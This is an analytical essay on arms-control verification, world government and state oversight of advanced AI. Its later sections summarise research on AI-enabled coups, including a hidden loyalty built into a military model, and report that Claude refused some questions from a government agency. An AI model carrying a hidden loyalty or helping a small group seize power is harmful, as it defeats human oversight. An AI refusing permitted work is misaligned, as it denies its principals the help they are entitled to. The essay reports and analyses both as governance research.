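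On this account, treaties have worked best when states had little use left for a weapon and inspectors had something to count. Many chemical stockpiles met both conditions, but biological weapons meet only the first. Because there is no inspectorate and violations are unlikely to be detected, restraint depends mostly on governments continuing to think that biological weapons are not worth having. They might change their minds if they could make a disease that they could control or vaccinate their own people against.

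## World authority and oversight designs that need less trust

Arms treaties leave punishment to governments, which often have other dealings with the violator that they don't want to put at risk. A world authority that could enforce the rules itself would remove this weakness. It would also be the most powerful government in history, and no outside power could correct it.

### The case for a world authority

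A world authority could end arms races by reliably punishing any state that armed, which would remove the gain from arming in the prisoner's dilemma.

In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper from the Institute for Futures Studies in Sweden, Jebari and Adler (2025) argue that a world system of governance is likely to emerge and would make human extinction less likely. They define this as global institutions that make war between states much rarer, settle disputes with an authority that states accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. The system could be a single world state or a closely bound union of states.

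They start from the idea that humanity is in a "time of perils", in which extinction risk is unusually high but will fall to a very low level if people survive the next few centuries. Ord puts the risk of extinction or irreversible collapse at one in six this century. If the risk stayed at that level, the cumulative risk over a thousand years would be 84 per cent. Anyone who hopes for a long human future therefore has to explain what would bring the risk down.

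Jebari and Adler think world governance would reduce threats to humanity mainly by preventing wars between great powers, the only states with enough weapons to threaten the whole species. It would also end the rivalry that leads great powers to develop dangerous technology carelessly in peacetime, as the Soviet Union did before the Sverdlovsk leak. And it would help with dangers that no state creates on purpose, such as pandemics. During Covid, governments hoarded protective equipment and some spread false stories about foreign vaccines.

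The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that a world government would greatly reduce the risk of human extinction. It would care about everyone, but the American government already has a reason to protect the 4.2 per cent of humanity who live in the United States. The American incentive to prevent extinction is therefore only about 20 times weaker than a world government's, which he thinks is too small a difference to reassure anyone who believes the risk is high. Jebari and Adler reply that a world government would also remove the rivalry that makes states take such risks. This answers the objection well for arms races, but less well for a laboratory accident or an attack by a small group, either of which could happen in a united world.

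### Whether one is coming

Jebari and Adler find predictions of world governance in three schools of international relations theory.

- Realists, who think states are driven by the need to survive, mostly rejected the idea until nuclear weapons made even small states able to destroy large ones. James Burnham wrote in 1947 that the result would be either the destruction of civilization or a world empire with a nuclear monopoly.
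- Constructivists explain what states do by the ideas they share. Alexander Wendt argued in 2003 that people and nations want others to recognise them as equals, and will fight for this even at the cost of their safety. He thinks only a world state could guarantee it to everyone, and guesses that one will emerge within about 200 years.
- Liberals expect trade, international institutions and democracy to bind countries together until war becomes practically impossible. World trade grew from about 25 per cent of global GDP in 1972 to about 63 per cent in 2022.

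These theories support one another less than they seem to, because Burnham's empire and the liberals' union of democracies are very different outcomes. Some prominent theorists expect neither. John Mearsheimer, a realist, argues that powerful states use institutions as tools and will not submit to them, and that the oceans prevent any country from conquering the world. Jebari and Adler rely on the liberals to answer the first argument, and answer the second by pointing to nuclear-powered fleets, drones and satellites. But weapons with a longer reach make world conquest easier without making a voluntary union more likely.

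They also ask whether a world system would last, since a brief one would not reduce the risk for long. They count stability as an advantage without considering that the stable system might be a tyranny.

### A tyranny with nothing outside it

The economist Bryan Caplan discusses that possibility in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He asks why the worst regimes of the twentieth century ended, and finds that other countries played a part in every case.

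Nazi Germany fell only because foreign armies defeated it. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their systems softened under successors who were no longer willing to do what was needed to keep them going. Failure at home did not bring these systems down. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and reform came when conditions were much better. Caplan thinks the successors lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, which senior officials were the most likely to see for themselves.

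A regime can cut itself off from the world, as North Korea has done, but it then stops learning from other countries and falls behind, until its neighbours can overthrow it at little risk. A world government would not face this dilemma, because its officials would have no better-run country to compare it with and no neighbour could overtake it. The world of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, divided among three equally miserable empires, would be nearly as stable.

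Rival states also give people somewhere to flee. Pasechnik exposed the Soviet biological programme from Britain, and Hussein Kamel fled from Iraq to Jordan. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin argues that ordinary citizens harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" by leaving. He adds that voters already know too little about what national governments do and would know even less about a world government.

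Caplan does not expect better surveillance to make tyrannies last longer, because the Soviet Union after Stalin could already keep people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. He thinks the greater threat to such regimes is a secret sceptic who rises to the top. He worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could screen such people out, and about medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely. He may underrate surveillance, because Bostrom's "freedom tags" would record everyone's private conversations, including those of officials, and a future reformer could not share his opinions with anyone for decades.

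### What the probabilities imply

Caplan estimates the chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He admits the estimate involves a lot of guesswork.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None, given what he knew in 2008 | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
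| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

On these figures, uniting the world makes lasting tyranny 250 times more likely but still leaves a three in four chance of avoiding it. The figures also imply that he puts the chance of a single world country at about 20 per cent at most, because a higher chance would push his overall estimate for lasting tyranny above 5 per cent.

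If a world authority halved Ord's estimated risk to one in twelve per century, the risk over a thousand years would fall from 84 to 58 per cent. That 26-point reduction is about the same size as the risk of tyranny that Caplan thinks unification would create. If the risk were only 1 per cent per century, halving it would reduce the thousand-year risk by less than five points, and unification would seem to add more risk than it removed.

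Caplan is much closer to the second view. On the blog Econlib (2008), he wrote that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause, and that he had never lost a night's sleep over his own scenario. People therefore disagree about world government largely because they disagree about how dangerous the world is without one. In the comparison, a thousand years of tyranny also counts as equal to extinction, but Caplan suggests that an eternity of tyranny might be worse.

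### What supporters answer

Bostrom suggested in correspondence with Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. He worried that a country with a breakthrough in a field such as nanotechnology or artificial intelligence might subjugate all the others. Caplan replied that no country could keep such a breakthrough to itself long enough to do so. He expects any world government to begin democratically but fears what it might become later.

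No totalitarian movement has ever taken power in a long-established democracy. This counts in favour of world government, but most of its citizens would never have lived in such a democracy.

Supporters can also argue that Caplan's check no longer works as it once did. Defeating Hitler took a war that killed tens of millions of people, and nobody could have liberated the Soviet Union in 1980 by invading it, because it had nuclear weapons. Outside powers can still remove weaker tyrants, as Vietnam removed the Khmer Rouge in 1979. When a tyranny has nuclear weapons, rival states now help its people mainly by setting an example and taking in refugees. These benefits matter, but a loose federation whose members ran their own affairs could probably preserve most of them.

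Bostrom concedes that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured it, the new rulers might never let anyone try an alternative and show that it worked better. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* makes a similar argument about surveillance and adds that an imperfect system could give people a false sense of security.

### Who speaks for humanity

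A world authority would need somebody to decide what threatens humanity. In 2020 the international relations scholar Nathan Sears proposed a policy of "existential security", in which governments would protect humanity's survival as they now protect the nation's. He drew on securitisation theory, which describes how leaders justify exceptional measures by presenting something as a threat to survival.

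Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, doubt that this way of thinking can be moved safely from the nation to the planet. Empires have often defined humanity or civilization in ways that left out the people they ruled. Threats are also usually specific and close, so an emergency may end when the threat has passed. A risk is a possibility of future harm, and because some possibility of catastrophe will always remain, emergency powers justified by risk might become permanent. They fear that existential security could serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

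Their argument is mostly conceptual, and no world authority exists to test it on. But powerful states have already made such claims. In 1945 Viscount Maugham wanted the United States to hold the atomic bomb as a trustee for humanity, and in 2003 the American and British governments justified invading Iraq as disarmament, though Iraq had already disarmed. However, the same fault is more obvious in appeals to national security, which openly put foreigners second.

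The essay *What if states don't listen?* defends limits on state sovereignty even if powerful countries mostly use them against weak ones. It argues that selective justice still prevents some catastrophes, which is better than preventing none. This argument overlooks the harm from false accusations, which give weak states a reason to arm. The essay also points out that powerful states sometimes obey international rulings, and that the United States has lost nearly half of its cases at the World Trade Organization. But the organisation's appeals body stopped hearing cases in 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

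### Replacing trust with structure

Some designs aim to provide part of the benefit of a world authority without requiring anyone to trust one. The table compares them by the four assumptions about states: purpose, candour, care and control.

| Design | Needs less | Still needs | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power divided among several authorities | Purpose, care | Control, and enough candour to notice a breach | Within countries and in Europe |
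| Warhead inspection that reveals no secrets | Candour about the objects shown | Candour about hidden weapons, and control | On metal cubes in a laboratory |
| Reports from insiders and citizens | Candour | Care for the people who report | In individual cases |
| Surveillance with provable limits | Care, purpose | Control of the system itself | No |
| Citizens' assemblies | Purpose | Candour towards the members | Yes, mostly as advisers |
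| Defensive technology | Candour, care | Purpose, to pay for it and share it | Yes, against natural diseases |

### Powers that restrain one another

The political scientist Daniel Deudney looks for a middle ground between rival states and a single ruler. In his 2007 book *Bounding Power*, he sets out a republican security theory, which argues that people are in danger both from unrestrained armed rivals (anarchy) and from an unrestrained ruler (hierarchy). Republics try to avoid both by dividing power among bodies that can block one another. Deudney's main example is the early United States, whose states kept their own militias under a weak federal government.

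As Jebari and Adler describe his view, this means demobilising nuclear weapons, separating their parts and slowing down their use. A state might, for example, store its warheads far from its missiles. Nobody would collect the weapons in one place. Using them would require several separate authorities to agree, so that states could still deter an attack but no single leader could start a war in minutes.

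Suppose there are five authorities. Each has a 10 per cent chance of falling into the hands of somebody who would abuse its power, and a 90 per cent chance of agreeing when force is really needed. If these chances are independent, the voting rule makes a large difference:

| Who must agree | Chance of abuse | Chance of acting when needed |
|---|---|---|
| A single authority | 10% | 90% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 99% |
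| All five | 0.001% | 59% |

The UN Security Council resembles the last row, because each of its five permanent members has a veto. The vetoes make it very hard for one country to misuse the council, but the council also often fails to act, as it did over Syria's use of chemical weapons. A majority rule looks better on both counts, though it would have to bind great powers that have always refused to give up their vetoes.

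The good results depend on the authorities being independent of one another. If there were a 2 per cent chance that a single ideology would capture all five at once, no voting rule could bring the chance of abuse below 2 per cent. Authorities with different histories, interests and sources of income would therefore be safer than five branches of the same bureaucracy.

The historical evidence is mixed. The American union broke down in 1861 over slavery, and the civil war left a much stronger central government. Western Europe has done better since 1951, when France, West Germany and four other countries agreed to pool their coal and steel. The French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, had said this would make war between France and Germany "not only unthinkable but materially impossible". None of the six has fought another since, but they also shared American protection and a common enemy,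 so the peace cannot be credited to pooling alone.

### Proving that a warhead is real

Under a treaty that limited every warhead, including those in storage, inspectors would need to confirm that each warhead was genuine before a state dismantled it. But no government will let foreigners take measurements that could reveal a warhead's design. According to *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), an ideal test must pass every real warhead, raise an alarm at every fake, and reveal nothing else to the inspector.

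Engineers first tried to build machines that would measure a warhead and display only "valid" or "invalid". But the warhead's owner may fear that the machine is recording secrets, and the inspector may fear that the owner has rigged it.

In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston propose a way to verify warheads without measuring anything secret. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, an idea from cryptography that convinces somebody a claim is true without giving them any other information. Their full proposal appeared in *Nature* in 2014.

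The test fires neutrons through the object at a row of detectors, where some neutrons leave visible bubbles. The number of bubbles in each detector depends on what the neutrons passed through, so the pattern would reveal the object's design. To hide the design, the host secretly adds bubbles to each detector before the test.

Suppose the two sides agree that every detector should end with 1,000 bubbles, as many as the beam would produce with nothing in the way. If the host knows that a real warhead lets through enough neutrons to produce 320 bubbles at one position, it preloads that detector with 680. At a position where the neutrons would produce 550, it preloads 450. A real warhead brings both totals to 1,000, a result the inspector could have predicted without the test. A fake that let through enough neutrons to produce 420 bubbles at the first position would bring that total to 1,100.

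The counts also vary by chance, and the size of this variation must not reveal anything secret. A count that averages 1,000 typically varies by about √1,000, or 32, so a total of 1,100 would be suspicious. If the host always preloaded exactly 680 bubbles, only the other 320 would vary, by about √320, or 18, and an inspector who saw many results could work out the secret number from this smaller variation. The host therefore uses neutrons to preload the detectors, so that the preload also varies by chance and the total varies as much as it would with no object there.

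A dishonest host could match the preload to the fake, adding 580 bubbles to the fake's 420. To prevent this, the inspector also tests a reference warhead that both sides accept as real. The host prepares a set of detectors for each object, and the inspector randomly decides which set to use on which object. Half the time the inspector swaps the sets, so the real warhead's total comes to 900 and the fake's to 1,100, which exposes the cheating. After five rounds, the host's chance of avoiding detection is 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent, in line with the 95 per cent confidence that Glaser (2015) gives in a presentation. A failed test also reveals something about the host's objects, which is another reason not to cheat.

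Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, extended the calculation to larger groups. If *n* objects include one real reference and *n* − 1 fakes, and a mismatched object still passes with probability *β*, the host's chance of escaping is at most

1/*n* + *β*(1 − 1/*n*)

With ten objects and *β* at 0.1, this is 19 per cent, and an independent second round would cut it to under 4 per cent.

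They also built the system and tested it on blocks of aluminium and steel cubes under a metal hood, in place of warheads. They compared one matching arrangement and four altered ones with a reference, adding up ten exposures for each to reach a total of 1,191 bubbles. The system confirmed matching objects and could detect significant differences. The test used only one angle and one neutron energy, and real warheads are far more complicated.

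If the reference warhead is fake, every matching fake will pass. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) suggests that inspectors make an unannounced visit to a missile base and pick the reference weapon at random, because a state is unlikely to keep fakes on its working missiles. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories examined the original proposal in Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues' *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (2015) and later developed a method called CONFIDANTE. According to R&D World, it needs no secret preload, and the inspector can make the measurement in real time.

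Even a perfect version would check only the objects the host presents. A government that declared 1,000 warheads and hid 50 would pass every test, so inspectors would still need other ways to find undeclared weapons.

### Reports from insiders and citizens

Hidden weapons are hard to find from outside, but the people who build them know where they are. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the American atomic bomb project in 1944, proposed that disarmament treaties rely partly on "societal verification". Each country would pass a law giving its citizens the right and the duty to report violations to an international body.

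No arms treaty has adopted the full scheme, and people who reported without its protection have often suffered as a result. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. Vil Mirzayanov, a Russian chemist who revealed the Novichok programme in 1992, was jailed for a time before prosecutors dropped the case.

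Legal protection would have to make staff far more likely to report a small programme to expose it. Judging by the defection rate from the Soviet biological programme, a programme with 500 staff would have about a 2 per cent chance of being exposed within twenty years. If protection and rewards made each employee 50 times more likely to report, that chance would rise to about 63 per cent. The case of the Iraqi informant "Curveball" showed that rewards can attract false reports, so somebody would have to check each claim before acting on it.

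The scheme would work worst in dictatorships, where it is most needed, because a dictator can sign a law that protects informants and then imprison them or their families. Citizens can avoid some of this danger by working from abroad. In 2021, for example, American researchers used commercial satellite pictures to find a large field of new missile silos in a Chinese desert, but such pictures can't show what is happening inside an ordinary laboratory.

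### Surveillance with provable limits

The physicist Michael Nielsen asks in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) whether a surveillance system could leave people freer than they are now. Such a system, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance", would detect preparations for a catastrophe while guaranteeing privacy and other freedoms. He uses "provably" to mean very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere.

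Nielsen is optimistic because past systems were so badly designed for this purpose. Secret police forces served the regime, usually had little outside supervision, and rarely divided the work among organisations with different motives. He also says Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet has done surprisingly little harm with it. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because Apple can't arrest anyone and a government can demand the data Apple holds.

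He presents the idea as a sketch, and nobody has built such a system. Zero-knowledge inspection shows that a machine can sometimes check one fact while hiding everything else, but checking whether an object matches a particular warhead is much simpler than checking whether a person is planning an attack.

False alarms would also limit what any guarantee could achieve. If one in a million of the world's eight billion people were dangerous, there would be 8,000 dangerous people. A system that identified 99 per cent of them but wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would flag eight million people by mistake, about a thousand for every dangerous person it identified. That is ten times the ratio Bostrom considers when he says that, after the loss of a few cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. Designers could promise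 that the software would ignore everyone else, but they could not promise that the police would treat the eight million well.

The guarantees would also last only while nobody could change the system. A new government might replace the software or the people who supervise it, so the design would need something like Deudney's separate authorities to protect it.

### Citizens as overseers

Luke Kemp wants citizens' juries to have power over dangerous industries, and governments have tried milder versions. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some genetic engineering experiments at local universities and asked a panel of residents, most of them without scientific training, to review the risks. After months of hearings, which gave the residents time to understand the question, the panel recommended allowing the work under stricter rules than the federal government required,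 and the council agreed.

Random selection makes an assembly hard to capture in advance. If one in ten people would support an abuse of power, the chance that most of 100 randomly chosen people would support it is far below one in a billion. But whoever writes the briefings can mislead all 100 at once. Members of the public could not have restrained the Soviet biological programme or the American plutonium injections without first learning that they existed.

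A national assembly may also care little about foreigners. A 100-member assembly chosen from the whole world would have about four Americans and 17 Chinese people, and could answer part of Hobson and Corry's objection about who speaks for humanity. A "Global Assembly" of 100 people chosen by lottery met in 2021 to discuss climate change, but no government had to follow its advice. If governments had to follow such an assembly's decisions, somebody would need the power to enforce them, which raises the same problem as a world authority.

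### Defences that need no policing

Some technologies protect people without anyone having to identify the attacker. Cleaner indoor air, protective equipment and vaccines, for example, can reduce infections whether a disease came from a terrorist, a government laboratory or an animal. Suppose each person with a new disease infects three others. An outbreak that began with ten people would infect about 590,000 in its tenth round of transmission. If these measures blocked 70 per cent of infections, each patient would infect only 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak would die out after about 100 cases.

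This is the appeal of differential technological development, which Bostrom supports, and of "d/acc", a similar programme by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Nielsen points out that neither explains how to make markets pay for it. A company that cleans the air in a railway station protects millions of people who will never be its customers, so companies will supply less of this protection than people need. He suggests taxes on technologies that harm others and new ways of financing public goods. He is also uneasy that answering every technological danger with more technology gives more power to the people who build it.

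Defence has worked very well against some natural diseases, including smallpox. Nobody has a comparable defence against a large nuclear attack, and a partial one might be dangerous. A missile shield too weak to stop a full attack could still stop the few missiles a rival had left after a surprise strike, so the rival might reasonably see the shield as preparation for such a strike.

A secret vaccine can create the same fear, because it would protect an attacker's own population. If the government that made the vaccine shared it with every country, the disease would lose most of its value as a weapon.

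## States as overseers of advanced AI

Most proposals for overseeing advanced AI borrow from nuclear arms control. They would have governments inspect, limit or jointly own the most capable systems. But AI can do the work of tax officials, police officers and soldiers, so it may change the governments that are supposed to oversee it.

### Four proposals

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes several bodies that governments could set up. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would write safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance, much as the IAEA does for nuclear material. An AI Safety Project would resemble CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and give leading researchers the computing power and models they need to make AI safer. The paper also considers a partnership that would develop and share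 advanced systems, and cites the Atomic Development Authority of the 1946 plan as a precedent. Staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the companies such bodies would oversee, helped write the paper.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a stricter plan in November 2025. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would cap the computation anyone may use to train an AI model. It would also ban research leading towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Governments would track the specialised chips that training requires and check how their owners use them. The researchers admit that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

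*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a scheme that needs no treaty. They expect rival states to sabotage any project that seems about to give one country lasting dominance, first with cyberattacks and, if those fail, by bombing data centres. They call the stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

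| Proposal | Who inspects | Who holds the most capable systems | What binds the strongest governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| International inspectorate | An international agency, perhaps with national regulators | Companies and governments, as now | Pressure from other governments |
| Joint research project | Its members, from inside | The project, if governments let it build them | Loss of access if they leave |
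| Treaty limiting development | The members, by tracking chips | Nobody, beyond the agreed limit | Fear that rivals would start again |
| Mutual deterrence | Rival intelligence agencies | Whoever can build them without being attacked | Threat of sabotage |

An inspectorate depends mainly on candour. A joint project needs, above all, to keep control of its models and computers, because anyone who stole the models or took over the computers might have the best AI in the world. Deterrence relies on the least goodwill, but it needs good judgment. Spies would have to tell an ordinary data centre from one that was about to give a rival dominance, and a country whose data centre was destroyed would have to accept the loss without starting a war.

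None of the four could easily force the United States or China to comply. Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and that an AI agency would also have to take account of the leading powers. Those powers might not join otherwise, but the governments with the most AI development to inspect would then help run the agency inspecting it.

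### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Wasil and colleagues conclude from earlier treaties that an AI agreement would probably need inspection from the start, since the lack of it weakened the BWC. The agreement could also reward members by sharing safe uses of the technology, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy. Sharing would raise *R* in the earlier formula for compliance, the reward a government gets only if it complies.

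The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on measurement. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is hard to count and that tests of a system's abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years and $10,000 in eight. Inspectors who began by watching a few companies would eventually have to watch thousands of small groups.

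Ho and colleagues expect that rival great powers will find it very difficult to monitor each other adequately. They add that these powers could still share an interest in the safety of advanced systems, and this may be the best reason for hope. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence brings two familiar dangers, losing to a rival and going to war, and a new one, people losing control of the AI. A country that won the race could still lose control of its AI.

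In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, arming alone was worth 4 to a state and mutual restraint 3. If any race to superintelligence has a chance *x* of ending in a loss of control worth −10 to both sides, racing alone is worth 4(1 − *x*) − 10*x*, which is less than 3 once *x* exceeds about 7 per cent. Above that level the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each side would rather hold back if it is confident that the other will too. Inspection would then be much more useful, because it could give each side that confidence.

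The calculation works only if leaders believe the danger is real. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, but they quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### How states could become misaligned

An inspectorate made up of states also assumes that governments will go on needing their people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, question this. They call a system aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want, and argue that AI could weaken the alignment of states in these steps:

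1. People influence governments openly, by voting and campaigning. They also do so without trying, because a state needs their labour, taxes and military service.
2. This need helped to shape modern states, as Tilly argued. Governments that wanted skilled workers, for example, had reason to provide schools. Even a dictator needs police who will obey him and a population that will not revolt.
3. Where the need is weaker, governments can ignore people more easily. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and use some of it to keep the elite and the army loyal.
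4. AI could reduce the need everywhere. A state could tax the profits of AI companies instead of wages, and use automated surveillance and weapons in place of police and soldiers who might refuse an order.
5. Governments would have strong reasons to make the change. Their rivals would be doing it, it would save money, and AI officials would not take bribes or build up power of their own.
6. The state would therefore gain power over people while losing its reasons to serve them.

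This could happen without anyone plotting it. Elections might continue, and crime might even fall, while politicians relied on AI to draft and interpret laws too complex for citizens to follow.

A simple example suggests that the incentive could disappear while people's work still has half its value. Suppose a government cares only about revenue and takes 30 per cent of what people earn. If a dollar spent on schools and clinics raises earnings by $4, the government gets back $1.20, a profit of 20 cents. If competition from AI halves the value of people's work, the same dollar raises earnings by only $2. The government then gets back 60 cents and has no reason to spend the dollar.

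Kulveit and colleagues argue that other institutions may not restrain the state, because influence between institutions can do harm as well as good. They cite tobacco companies, which used their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. They also warn that fixing a problem in one area can create a weakness in another. If the state supported workers who had lost their wages, those workers would be less poor, but the state would gain economic leverage over them.

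### Objections to the argument

Pensioners are the best counterexample. They pay less tax than workers and do not serve as soldiers, but democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. Votes might protect everyone else in the same way. But workers and soldiers have their own reasons to support pensioners, since they are pensioners' children and expect to retire themselves. No country has tried to sustain a democracy when hardly anyone was economically useful.

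The evidence from oil is also mixed. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found in 2011 that oil wealth did not generally make them more authoritarian, while Michael Ross found that it has helped dictators survive, especially since the 1970s. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. If Norway is a guide, a country that has strong courts and parties before AI income arrives is more likely to keep them.

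A more difficult objection is that a state's dependence on its people's labour has often given them little protection. Stalin and Mao needed their peasants' work and still starved millions of them. Kulveit and colleagues write that systems which failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed, but Caplan traced the softening of communist rule to the example of freer countries, not to failure at home. If he is right, the safeguard AI would remove is weaker than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, and the example of freer countries would matter more.

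"Gradual Disempowerment" concedes that no one has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent the process it describes. This is a reason to be cautious about giving states new powers on the assumption that they will stay as responsive to their citizens as they are now.

### Seizing power without followers

A few people could also use AI to take power quickly. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe several ways to do it. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into a model that the army later adopts, or a small group could keep the best systems for itself and use them to plan, hack and persuade.

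Coups have always needed helpers. The Moscow coup of August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. If a plot needs 100 people and each has a 95 per cent chance of cooperating, the chance that all of them cooperate is about 0.6 per cent. If AI cuts the number to ten, the chance rises to about 60 per cent. Soldiers watch what others do, so their choices are not independent, and the real difference would probably be smaller.

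Hardware still limits the danger, because a government cannot replace its soldiers until it has machines that can do their work. Davidson and his co-authors want safeguards in place before then. They suggest that military AI should obey the law instead of any one leader, that outside experts should check it for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions should have access to the same capabilities.

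A model that refused to take part in a coup would restore some of the protection that disobedient soldiers used to provide. But people could die if it also refused a lawful order in battle. American courts have already considered this problem.

### Rules that stop at the state's own uses

The European Union has some of the strongest legal powers over AI developers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from companies that make general-purpose models (such as those behind chatbots), test the models itself, and order a company to withdraw one. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

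However, the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private firm operates them. A company that sells a model to the public must still follow the rules, but the Act does not cover an intelligence agency's use of its own version. The exemption partly reflects the EU's treaties, which leave national security to each member state, and national courts can still act. But exempting these uses means trusting operators to have good purposes and take care in the areas where the record of weapons programmes gives most reason for doubt.

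The American federal government has asked companies to police themselves. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could make the companies more candid if the public saw the results. The accord places its duties on the companies, so it does little to answer doubts about whether the government can be trusted.

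### The US–China dialogue

In late September the United States and China announced talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

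On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed "globalist" regulation. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, a Brazilian report on the meeting, says that officials still had to settle the details of a warning channel.

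Bessent then said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This seems to go further than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But this is Bessent's account, and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xi, from Chinese state media, on keeping AI in general under human control.

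The pledge depends almost entirely on candour. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a state has, but not whether an officer considered a target or merely approved a computer's choice. A warning channel requires less of governments, because a government may want to report an accident if its rival might otherwise mistake it for an attack.

The two countries are still competing. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips it rents in data centres abroad. Bessent said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report with mostly Chinese contributors, argues that such controls leave less room for cooperation and calls for a system centred on the United Nations.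 China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Each government favours the arrangement that would restrain its rival more than itself, so its position is weak evidence of how much it cares about humanity.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War. The two later disagreed over how the military could use Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

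In February 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, to drop these limits. In March he declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed the department to keep Anthropic's products out of defence contracts.

The department argued that it could not rely on Claude. Its evidence, as described in the law firm Steptoe's note *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), was that Claude would not answer some questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

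Anthropic said the government was using a law meant for hostile foreign suppliers to punish it for its public statements on AI safety. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a note by another law firm sympathetic to the company, says that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals and that the government had dropped a claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery.

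Courts have split over the two designations. In August a federal judge in California struck down one and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the Washington case covers risks from "any person", while the law in the California case concerned an "adversary". The majority also concluded that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy. The dissenting judge thought the law in the Washington case also required malicious intent.

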